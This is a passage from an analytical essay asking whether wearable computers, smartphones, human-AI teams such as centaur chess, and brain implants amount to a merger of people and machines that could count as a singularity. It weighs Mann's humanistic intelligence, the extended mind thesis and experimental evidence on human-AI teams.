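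The EyeTap applies the same approach to sight. Mann wore one dating from about 1998 at the museum interview. A mirror set at 45 degrees diverts light headed for his eye into a camera. A computer processes the picture, and a projector turns the result back into light and sends it into the eye. Mann calls the projector an aremac, "camera" spelled backwards. In *Wearable Computing*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Mann (2001) compares the arrangement to a hearing aid, which processes the signal between a microphone and a speaker.

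The projected picture also has to appear at the right distance, or the wearer's eye must refocus between it and the real objects nearby. In one design, the camera's autofocus also controls the aremac, so distant objects look distant. A second design measures the eye's own focus and adjusts both the camera and the aremac to match. A third, for two eyes, uses the left camera's autofocus to set the right camera, both aremacs and the angle at which the eyes converge.

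Because the light passes through the computer, the EyeTap can remove things from view as well as add them. For a welder, it can darken the arc and brighten the surroundings. Mann told the museum that he could read the lettering on lit light bulbs. The 2001 paper shows an EyeTap replacing a billboard with a picture the wearer would rather see. Glasses with a transparent display can put text over a billboard but generally cannot block its light.

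### Humanistic intelligence

Mann set out his theory of humanistic intelligence in a 1998 paper in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* and in the 2001 introduction. The term refers to intelligence that arises when a person is part of a computer's feedback loop and the two are "inextricably intertwined". The idea resembles a 1960s proposal by the engineer Douglas Engelbart to use computers to augment the human intellect. Engelbart imagined many people in a large amphitheatre sharing one mainframe, but Mann wanted to put the computer on the body, where it could respond to whatever the wearer was doing.

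A peripheral is ordinarily a device attached to a computer, such as a keyboard or a screen. In Mann's theory, the person uses the computer as a peripheral for sensing, storing and displaying information, and the computer also uses the person's mind and body as a peripheral.

In Mann's radar clothing, the radar detects something moving, the computer picks out the part of the signal that comes from approaching objects, and vibrators press on the wearer's back. The wearer turns around, which changes what the radar and cameras receive, and the loop begins again. Neither the person nor the computer could produce this behaviour alone.

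Mann also suggested dividing the wearer's heart rate by their footstep rate as a rough sign of distress. A robbery victim's heart speeds up while their feet stop, so the ratio rises sharply. The computer could then alert a group of friends and relatives without waiting for a command. Mann preferred this to calling the police because he expected automatic calls to them could produce many false alarms.

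A device that embodies humanistic intelligence has three modes of operation. The first is constancy, meaning the device is never completely off and is always ready for use. A calculator left running in a pocket does not qualify, because its owner has to take it out to press a key or read the display. Mann considers a wristwatch a borderline case, because it runs constantly but the wearer must turn it into view. Constancy lets a wearable camera save what happened before the wearer decided to record, which could help a reminder system recognise a face.

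In the second mode, augmentation, the wearer is mainly doing something else, such as walking down stairs, and the computer should help without demanding attention. In the third mode, mediation, the computer stands between the wearer and the surroundings. It can filter what comes in, as with the billboard, or control what information goes out. Mann thought that controlling outgoing information this way could protect privacy better than a desktop computer can, because an attacker has more trouble getting between a person and a machine they rarely take off.

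Signals can travel along six paths between the person, the computer and their surroundings. Mann gives each path a name that describes how a good device should behave.

| Signal path | Mann's term | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings to person | unmonopolizing | the device does not have to cut the wearer off from the world |
| Person to surroundings | unrestrictive | the wearer can do other things while using it |
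| Computer to person | observable | the wearer can perceive its output at almost any time |
| Person to computer | controllable | the wearer can take over at any time, even from an automatic process |
| Surroundings to computer | attentive | the device senses what is happening around it |
| Computer to surroundings | communicative | the wearer can use it to communicate with other people |

The feedback loop between person and computer consists of a path in each direction, and both have to work. In 2013 Mann deliberately disrupted one of them in an art installation, a push-button light switch with a random delay of three to five seconds. About one press in ten had no effect. Users who saw nothing happen often pressed again, which turned the light off before it had come on. Although they could send commands, they didn't see the results soon enough to control the light.

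All six requirements concern how close the connection is and who controls it, and none sets a level of ability. A simple device could satisfy them all, while a highly capable program that runs on a distant computer and ignores its users would fail most of them. Mann's purpose was partly political. The 1997 essay contrasts "smart rooms", which watch the people in them, with "smart people", who own the technology and decide what it does.

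### The 2013 paper and its condition

*The Society of Intelligent Veillance*, a 2013 paper by Mann, Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, adds superhuman intelligence to the theory. "Veillance" is a general word for watching that covers both surveillance from above and what Mann calls sousveillance, or watching from below, for example with a wearable camera.

In his 2016 article, Mann quotes the paper's definition of humanistic intelligence. The definition's first sentence repeats the 2001 definition almost word for word. The second sentence is about a wearable computer that works in this way and has become as intelligent as a human brain. Person and computer together would then be far more powerful, and the result would be "superhuman intelligence within the single 'cyborg' being".

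The University of Toronto's staff biography *Mann, Steve* credits all three men with creating humanistic intelligence, and Mann told the museum that they introduced the concept in the 2013 paper. But he had already described it in 1997 and defined it in 2001, both times as sole author. The second sentence is therefore the important addition, because without it humanistic intelligence involves no claim that anyone becomes superhuman. *All Reality* (2018) later describes it as AI with a human in the loop, and requires only that technology act as an intermediary between people and their environment.

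The 2013 paper's definition of the singularity requires a machine that equals a human brain. Citing the paper as evidence that wearables have already brought about the singularity ignores this condition. The requirement is lower than Good's, whose ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human by itself. Under the 2013 definition, the combination of person and machine is what becomes superhuman, but the definition does not explain how. Two people of equal ability often do better together than either does alone, but nobody calls them superhuman, so the claim needs a reason why a person and a wearable would be different. A very fast exchange of information might be one.

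Mann also uses the word "sensularity", short for "sensory singularity", an idea often credited to Mann and his two co-authors on the 2013 paper. In *IEEE Consumer Electronics Magazine*, Mann (2015) recommends that designers think about "the sensularity" and humanistic intelligence "instead of singularity and AI". He presents it as an alternative to the singularity because, he argues, AI aims to replace people and humanistic intelligence does not. This does not support the claim that Good's or Vinge's singularity has arrived. Even if a sudden spread of cameras and sensors deserves its own name, it would be a change in what people can perceive and record.

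### Do AI glasses meet the condition?

In 2001, Mann believed that he and at most a dozen or so of his students were the only people living continuously in a computer-mediated reality. He expected wearable computers to become widespread in the near future. Thad Starner, an American computer scientist who has worn a computer of his own design since 1993, was another of the few daily users. Most people adopted the smartphone first. It replaced pagers and electronic organisers, as Mann thought a wearable would, but it fails his test of constancy because it stays in a pocket or bag much of the time.

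AI glasses are closer to what Mann had in mind. They look much like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, microphones and small speakers, and they connect to an AI assistant that usually runs on remote computers. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses are a well-known example. A wearer can ask about an object in front of them, listen to a translation or take a picture without using their hands. Some models also display text or images in a lens.

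These glasses fit parts of Mann's theory. They support augmentation, since the wearer can use them while walking or cooking. It is less clear that they provide constancy, because the microphones can stay on for a spoken command but the camera does not normally record all day. The assistant therefore cannot retrieve a face that the wearer saw a minute before asking. Glasses with clear lenses provide almost no mediation of sight. Mann's ideal in 2001 was a system that the wearer "owns, operates, and controls", but the wearer of these glasses doesn't control the whole system, because a company runs the assistant and can change it.

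An AI assistant in a pair of glasses matches a brain at some intellectual work, but not in general. The leading AI models of 2026 outperform most specialists at some kinds of mathematics and programming, and the glasses can pass questions to such a model. It would be hard to exclude the model for running somewhere else, since Mann's early systems also relied on a radio link. But a brain also keeps learning from experience and controls a body in the physical world. *From Sensor-Empowered Ubiquitous Computing to Embodied Intelligence*, a review of progress towards computers that blend into everyday life, lists lifelong learning and autonomous physical interaction among the unfulfilled goals. It classes wearable computing as partly achieved, and the seamless symbiosis of people, machines and environment as not achieved.

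The two halves of the condition are also in tension. The 2001 paper advises against an interface so intelligent that it confuses the user, and says the link between cause and effect should be continuously visible. An EyeTap makes this link visible because the picture changes as soon as the wearer's head moves, but someone who hears an answer from a large AI model can't see how the model reached it. As the assistant becomes more capable, it may meet the requirement for intelligence while its loop with the wearer becomes harder to follow.

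Mann's plans moved toward devices that require less of the wearer. In 2001, he wanted a device from which the user must also learn, and he warned that some devices had taken years of use to feel like natural extensions of the mind and body. In 2017, he said "You don't need to do anything, really" about glasses under development that would respond to brain waves and use machine learning to work out what the wearer wanted to see.

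### Sensing, recall and intelligence

Most of what Mann built improves sensing or recall. The radar clothing lets a wearer sense that someone is approaching, and a face-recognising camera could supply a forgotten name. Both can lead to better decisions, because people often fail when they lack a fact. But the wearer still has to reason about the new information with the same brain as before. A detective with a perfect record of every conversation could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

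Mann wrote in 1997 that after years of using his equipment, he had come to rely on it to see properly. This dependence is good evidence of a merger, since removing the device would have impaired him. However, people who rely on ordinary glasses are also impaired without them, so his dependence is poor evidence of superior ability.

AI glasses differ from the earlier devices because an assistant can do some of the reasoning. To find out what wearing the assistant adds, a researcher would need to give the same problems to people with the glasses, people with the same assistant on a desktop computer, people with no assistant, and the assistant alone. If the glasses group did no better than the desktop group, any benefit would come from the assistant rather than from wearing it. If the assistant did best alone, the wearer's involvement would be lowering its performance. A study of memory should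 also test people after they take the glasses off, since the device can retrieve a name without helping the wearer remember it.

Reviews of wearable technology sometimes blur these distinctions. *Advances and Challenges in Wearable Sensors for Health Monitoring* suggests that sensors are leading to a new way of producing knowledge, in which cognition is "increasingly distributed across hybrid human–machine systems". A watch that detects an irregular heartbeat shares the work of detecting it with its wearer and perhaps a doctor, but this does not show how well the three of them think.

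### Applying the four tests

Mann's own devices do not pass the level test. They gave him senses that no unaided person has, such as the ability to see radio waves, but Good's definition covers all intellectual activities. A person with AI glasses is a harder case. The pair would beat almost any unaided human on some problems, but so would the AI model alone. Any claim to pass the test would therefore rest on the model's ability, not the merger, unless the pair could do important work that the model could not.

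In humanistic intelligence, "feedback" means signals passing back and forth between a person and a computer, often many times a second. In the next test, it means that each gain in ability makes the next gain come sooner. A thermostat and a heater also form a loop, but neither gets better at its job. Mann's work probably involves some feedback of the second kind, since a device that makes radio waves visible can help an engineer place an antenna in the next device. But nothing in Mann's history suggests that the gains came faster and faster. At the museum in 2017 he was wearing a 19-year-old prototype, although he was building newer glasses at the time.

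Wearable computers have spread too slowly to meet the speed test. They took about half a century to get from Mann's first device to ordinary shops, and they have not reached everyone. The review of health sensors reports limited use among older people and in poorer settings because of cost, weak connections and a lack of digital skills. Institutions have had time to respond, though they have not always done so well. In *Sousveillance*, for example, Mann writes of facing discrimination as a cyborg. The assistant in AI glasses can improve much faster than the glasses spread, because a company can replace the model on its own computers without changing the hardware, but that speed comes from AI development.

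Wearables have also not caused a rupture so far. They have changed how some people work, record events and find their way around, but earlier experience remains a good guide to most of life. Mann's forecasts are evidence of this continuity. In 2001 he predicted that people would replace the several devices they carried with one simple wearable device. He was wrong about how soon most people would wear it, but he foresaw the general direction decades ahead.

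## Smartphones and human-computer teams

Few people have worn a computer as Mann did, but billions carry a phone. In June 2011 Kyle Munkittrick, a bioethics blogger writing for *Discover* magazine, proposed that phones were an early stage of a "Cybernetic Singularity", a gradual blending of brains and computers. He relied on philosophers' argument that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind, and on chess players' finding that a human with a computer could beat either one alone. The philosophical argument concerns how closely the person and the device are connected, but most definitions of the singularity depend more on how capable the pair is, which the chess result addresses.

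### The Cybernetic Singularity

*The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity* (Munkittrick, 2011) joined a dispute that the science-fiction writer Charles Stross had started. Stross doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Supporters of the idea replied that an AI need not think as people do. The economist Robin Hanson objected that "intelligence" was too vague a word to support their claims. Munkittrick thought both sides had left people out.

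He compared a person and a computer to the two halves of a brain. The computer supplies calculation, data analysis and recall, and the person supplies abstraction and invention. The contrast between a logical left brain and a creative right brain is a popular simplification, but he needed it only as an analogy for dividing the work. Phones already did some of the computer's work in 2011. Better interfaces would connect the computer more closely to the nervous system, until neither the person nor an outside observer could tell where the brain's work ended and the computer's began.

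Munkittrick put the singularity at that last stage, "the perfection of the mind-computer interface". By his definition, phone users have not reached it, since anyone who looks up a date on a phone knows which part of the work the phone is doing.

His definition also doesn't require any particular level of ability. A person with a flawless connection to a pocket calculator would satisfy it without becoming superhuman at anything except arithmetic. He expected no hard takeoff, because interfaces improve in small steps and no augmented person would be far ahead of the others. He called the process "the logical extension" of something people have done since they invented language, which makes it more a continuation than a rupture.

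He thought this path had moral and practical advantages over building a separate AI. An adult can consent to an implant, but nobody can ask an artificial mind whether it wants to exist. Engineers could start from working devices, such as cochlear implants, and would not have to reproduce imagination, which they barely understood.

This division of labour has not held up well. Munkittrick believed that no computer of his time could do any creative thinking, and that building machines for tasks people are naturally good at "seems pointless". Companies have since built programs that write, draw and compose, and millions of people use them. His argument against a runaway also assumed that each augmented mind would have a human at its centre, supplying what the machine lacked, and this assumption gets weaker as machines gain those abilities.

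### Otto's notebook

The philosophical support comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Andy Clark is a philosopher of cognitive science, and David Chalmers, also a philosopher, later defined the core sense of the singularity. According to a footnote, Clark is listed first because he believed the thesis more strongly.

Clark and Chalmers began with the game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers imagined a future player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat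 the button differently. They argued that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

Their best-known example extends this argument from thinking to belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because he uses the notebook the way Inga uses her memory.

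They did not think that every useful object belongs to its owner's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a strong case:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it contains something relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

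Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether Otto must have consciously accepted the information in his notebook earlier, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They also held that a short interruption in access doesn't matter. Otto still has the beliefs recorded in his notebook when he showers without it, just as Inga keeps hers while she is asleep.

A phone's address book fits these conditions well, because its owner entered the addresses, carries them everywhere and uses them without a second thought. Web pages fit less well, and Clark and Chalmers expected the internet "to fail on multiple counts" for most people, although certain files on a person's computer might qualify. It is even harder to count an AI assistant's answer as a belief the user already held, because it may contain something the user has never read or thought before. It is more plausible to count the assistant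 as part of the user's thinking, as a calculator might be. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about beliefs from the claim about thinking and regards the one about beliefs as more contentious.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raise the main objection. They accept that Otto and his notebook constantly affect each other, but deny that this makes the notebook part of his mind. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil must think that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. In their view, marks on paper have meaning only because people agree on it, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Human memory also has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as a tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best.

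Clark replied that it makes no more sense to ask whether a pencil thinks than to ask whether a single neuron does, since either might be part of something that thinks without thinking itself. Coupling matters because it lets the notebook guide Otto's actions as memory would. A creature whose memory lacked the human patterns would still remember things. Menary's (2010) collection *The Extended Mind* includes both sides' arguments.

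Clark's reply fully answers the joke about the pencil, but it does not give a sharp line between part of a mind and a heavily used tool. He and Chalmers had accepted that some cases would have no definite answer. Answering the question about the singularity does not require a sharp line.

In a 2025 article on generative AI for *Nature Communications*, Clark argued that people have always built outside resources into their thinking, and that AI continues this habit. He pointed to Go players, whose moves became more original after programs surpassed them. He also wanted people to get better at judging when to trust an AI. This advice is sensible, but it is in tension with the Otto example, in which the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind partly because he accepts what it says automatically. By that standard, a user who checks every answer is less closely connected to the AI, but will probably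 make fewer mistakes.

### If a phone is enough, so was writing

Even if Clark is right that a phone can be part of its owner's mind, it doesn't follow that a singularity has happened. Otto's notebook uses only handwriting, a technology about five thousand years old. If extending the mind were enough, the singularity would have happened by the time people invented writing, and perhaps when they developed language. Clark and Chalmers suggest that language, by letting people think with things outside their heads, may explain much of "the intellectual explosion in recent evolutionary time".

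An advocate of the merger view could accept this and call writing a singularity. Writing made large states, legal codes and science possible, and people without it could hardly have foreseen them, so it arguably counts as a singularity under Ulam's sentence. But then the advocate has no reason to say that the singularity is happening now. To single out the present, they would have to identify something a phone can do that a notebook can't, such as calculate or reason. That argument would depend on the phone's abilities, whether or not the phone is part of the mind.

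Claims that people are already part machine often pass over this step. Clark called people "natural-born cyborgs" in a 2003 book, and Sam Altman, who now leads OpenAI, cited phones as evidence that a merger was under way in his 2017 essay "The Merge". More recently, Nathan Gardels (2026) made a similar claim in *We Are Already Post-Human*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He draws on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who says people are "post-human" because they share their thinking and decisions with computers. She points out that if all the computers crashed, people in advanced societies could not transport food, fly aircraft or run the stock market.

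This is good evidence of dependence, but Hayles also says that people would die without their gut bacteria, and nobody thinks those bacteria make anyone more intelligent. She does not regard interdependence as new either, since in her view humans have never been the separate, self-governing individuals that Enlightenment thinkers described. If so, people were post-human before they had computers, and the word cannot mark a recent break.

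Gardels defines the Singularity as the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines, and places the present only "some distance along the continuum" towards it. He also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who says "we are already in the Singularity". Kelly means a continuing process with no threshold, which people cannot see clearly from inside and will recognise only in retrospect.

It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this claim. It has much the same weakness that Kelly found in Kurzweil's chart, since someone in 1900 could also have said that a great change was under way and would become clear only later.

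### Two amateurs and three computers

Munkittrick also supports his view with a testable claim about performance. His example was Advanced Chess, a form of the game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced in 1998, in which each player could consult a computer during play. Munkittrick wrote that a person and a computer playing together were "far superior" to either playing alone.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. He hoped that Advanced Chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team, would combine "the best of man and machine" and produce the highest level of chess ever played. People later called such a team a centaur, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.

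The most famous test was a 2005 tournament on the website Playchess. Chess sites normally try to catch players who use computers, as The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) notes, but this "freestyle" event allowed any combination of people and machines. Entrants included grandmasters, who hold chess's highest title, and Hydra, a supercomputer with special chess hardware. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both Hydra entries went out early. After the quarter-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet.

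Four days later, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won as "ZackS" with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the team of the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. If neither side had used computers, the weaker player's expected score under the standard rating formula would be 1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about one point in every 317 games.

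Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer promising moves, either from their own experience or from the moves that their chess programs agreed on. Each then explored different lines, and when one found a strong continuation, they compared the programs' evaluations of it. They knew from long practice which kinds of position each program misjudged. They also watched for the horizon effect, in which a program misses an important consequence because it lies beyond the last move the program examines.

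Their opening preparation mattered too. In the decisive game they used a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. He had tested the opening in hundreds of games between programs. By the time they played the advance, they had gained two minutes on their clock, while Dobrov's team was using up its time. Later in the game they rejected the move nearly every program recommended, because another fitted their plan better.

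Kasparov's formula, quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, was that "Weak human + machine + better process" beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The tournament was evidence that people could add something to the programs of 2005, but it was one event decided by short matches, and the formula applies only to those programs.

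### What became of the human player

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He judged the moves using Stockfish 4, a much later program. Teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's top-ranked move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their errors. The human contribution was noticeable but modest by then.

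The advantage of human-computer teams in chess did not last. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess as a model for future work, judged that in 2008 a human with a computer was generally better than a computer alone in a 90-minute game. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big…* reported that a few years later this was less and less true. The programs had become so fast and strong that they no longer needed a person to guide them to the right moves.

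Correspondence chess shows the same change under conditions that favour the human. Players may use computers freely and think about a move for days. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by finding moves that programs could not find. In one game, a book and the programs of the time recommended a line that led to a drawn endgame, but he found a rook move that led to a winning one. Programs based on neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from large numbers of games, have largely removed this advantage, and strong events now often end with every game drawn.

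Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one of the games he drew. Excluding the forfeiting player's games, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports one ordinary decisive result among the other 120.

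Draws are ambiguous evidence because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. The finalists may have played so close to perfectly that no human or machine could do better. Science and engineering have no such obvious limit, so the draws do not show that people will have nothing to add there.

Choosing between programs had been one of the human's main jobs, and software has taken that over as well. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Cowen, Marginal Revolution, 2024) describes a system built by the AI company DeepMind that combines up to ten chess programs with different strategies. When one approach stalls, the system turns to another. It played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero chess program alone, and it was also better at puzzles designed to confuse computers.

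*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) gives a more favourable picture of the human role. It compares the same people in tournaments of ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine chess, in which programs play by themselves but people select and adjust them. Skill at ordinary chess stopped predicting success once programs entered the competition. Skill at working with the programs produced lasting differences between players, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess skill. This fits the amateurs' victory in 2005. The study shows that some people manage programs better than others, but a strong program might still do just as well without human intervention.

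Writers disagree about how far chess is a guide to other work. In 2018, the writer Gwern argued that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. A commenter on *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) objected that chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so it is a poor guide to most human activity. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess when the centaurs were winning. That is a fair criticism of them, and of Munkittrick, but it does not support Gwern's own forecast, which needs evidence from other kinds of work.

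### Experiments on human-AI teams

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which makes it possible to distinguish augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Munkittrick's claim about chess was a claim of synergy.

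To compare such different tasks, the study used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary. Human-computer teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone. On average, then, leaving the task to the stronger partner would have produced better results.

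Results varied widely around the average. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Teams also did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, but this figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

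One of the experiments shows why the stronger partner matters. Participants saw an AI's suggestion and then made the final decision about either which bird a photograph showed or whether a hotel review was fake. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. The last column of the table is an added calculation of how often at least one partner would be right if their errors were unrelated, which is the best a team could do by choosing between the two answers.

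| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

On the bird task, people came close to the best possible result because they could usually tell when the AI was wrong. There was plenty of room for improvement on the review task, but people were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging whose answer to trust. If they are right, a team's advantage will tend to disappear as the AI improves, as it did in chess.

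These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
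| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two sets of studies show the same pattern, though they barely overlap. The larger loss in 2026 does not prove that teams are getting worse, because the margins of error overlap. Few of the newer experiments tested the AI alone, and the analysis left out work that had not yet been peer reviewed, so it is probably weak evidence about the newest models. The analysis does undermine Munkittrick's division of labour, because people alone and AI alone performed about equally well on creative tasks.

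Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This division of work is closer to what Munkittrick had in mind than having both answer the same question. But studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers call for controlled experiments to test whether the division itself helped.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI. They gained even with a weak AI that scored below the typical person, and even on problems that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. The least able people gained most. Despite its title, the study compares the team with the person alone, so it measures what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. A strong AI working alone could still outscore the team.

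In medicine, a person working with a language model can do much worse than the model alone. In a 2025 trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave descriptions of medical problems to 1,298 people in Britain. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a group that used ordinary sources such as search engines. Users often left out details that the model needed, or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its reply.

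In early 2025, the research group METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. But the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to doubt people who report that AI has made them more capable.

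### Merged or replaced

The average gains in these experiments are far too small to pass the level test. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations moves an average person to about the 70th percentile of people working unaided. That gain is useful, but about three in ten unaided people would still score higher.

The result is very different on particular tasks. Anyone with a chess program on their phone can beat the world champion, but the program chooses the moves and the owner only has to copy them. Chess alone is also too narrow for the level test. An AI that did reach the required level across a wide range of intellectual work would pass with or without a human user.

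Clark and Chalmers argue that an outside object belongs to a thinking system if removing it makes the system less capable, as removing part of the brain would. The same test can be applied to the owner, by checking whether performance falls when the person is removed. In the bird task, it would have fallen from 90 to 73 per cent, so the person was a working part of the team. In the hotel review task, it would have risen from 69 to 73 per cent.

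An advocate of merger might object that this check assumes the program is separate from the player's mind. If the program is part of that mind, then the player is superhuman at chess, and what the neurons contribute is irrelevant, just as we don't judge a mathematician by what half of their brain could do alone. This position is consistent, but it makes the merger irrelevant to whether there has been a singularity. The program had the ability before it joined anyone's mind, so Good's definition would apply to the program alone. The position also fits poorly with Vinge's condition that the users themselves be superhumanly intelligent, since a person who copies moves may not be able to explain any of them.

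*Homo Cyberneticus* (Rekimoto, 2019) revisits a similar distinction that the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider drew in 1960. In what he called symbiosis, a person and a computer work closely together, and each supplies abilities the other lacks. He contrasted this with devices that merely extend a person, such as glasses, and with machines that people extend, such as an automated factory that still needs a few operators. The amateurs of 2005 were close to symbiosis. A correspondence player who mostly enters a program's moves is more like the factory operator, and so is someone who only approves the output of an AI that does research with little human help.

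A person whose removal would leave the result as good or better has been replaced in the work itself, however closely they are connected to the machine. They may still matter a great deal, because they can decide which problem to work on, refuse to act on an answer and take responsibility for the outcome. A patient may have good reasons to want a doctor to keep this control, but it does not make the doctor more intelligent.

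A person and a computer can merge closely, with both contributing, as in a system that the computer scientist Jun Rekimoto helped to build. An ultrasound probe records the movements inside a person's mouth as they form words silently, and a neural network turns the images into a voice. The person hears the result and learns to adjust their movements, much as a child learns to talk. The system needs both the person and the network to produce the voice. It could let someone with damaged vocal cords speak, which most people can already do.

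## Brain implants

A brain implant joins a person to a computer more closely than a phone or a pair of glasses does, because it takes its signals directly from neurons. As of late 2026, implants let some paralysed people type, speak or move a cursor, in a few cases as fast as an able-bodied person uses a mouse. Most people can already do these things, so those who see implants as a route to the singularity argue that they could do more. In their view, people think much faster than they can type or talk, and a fast enough link to a computer would let them use abilities that their bodies now limit.

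### How an implant works

Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses, which an electrode close to them can detect. The motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, keeps producing these pulses when a paralysed person tries to move, even though the signal no longer reaches the muscles. During calibration, the user attempts movements that the computer asks for, and software learns which firing patterns go with which movement. In a simple decoder, the cursor's speed in one direction is a weighted sum:

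*v* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r*₁ is the firing rate at the first electrode and *w*₁ is its weight, set during calibration. Newer decoders use neural networks, which can also detect patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

The same method can produce text. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system whose users attempt finger movements as if typing on a keyboard. The decoder turns their brain activity into letters, and a language model predicts the most likely words. After as few as 30 practice sentences, the faster of the two users reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. The other typed up to 47 characters a minute, or about nine words, at 81 per cent accuracy, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type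 their thoughts*.

A speech implant decodes attempts to talk. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, has used one at home for about 3,800 hours over two years without researchers present. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Harrell also works full time with it.

Electrodes can also send signals into the brain, by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. In one experiment, stimulation that produced a sense of touch helped a user control a robotic arm. Doctors also use stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. But most communication implants only record brain activity. Their users see the result on a screen, so the feedback still reaches the brain through the eyes.

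Harrell is essential to his system because he supplies the words. This makes the implant a much better example of merger than a phone that picks chess moves. But he could have said the same things himself before he became ill.

### The companies and their results

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. Its implant is about the size of a quarter and sits in the skull, with fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first recipient in January 2024. He had previously used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant lets him move a cursor, which he can use to open the same AI chat windows as everyone else. Vance overstates what the device does in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, when he writes that while other people use AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right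 into his brain".

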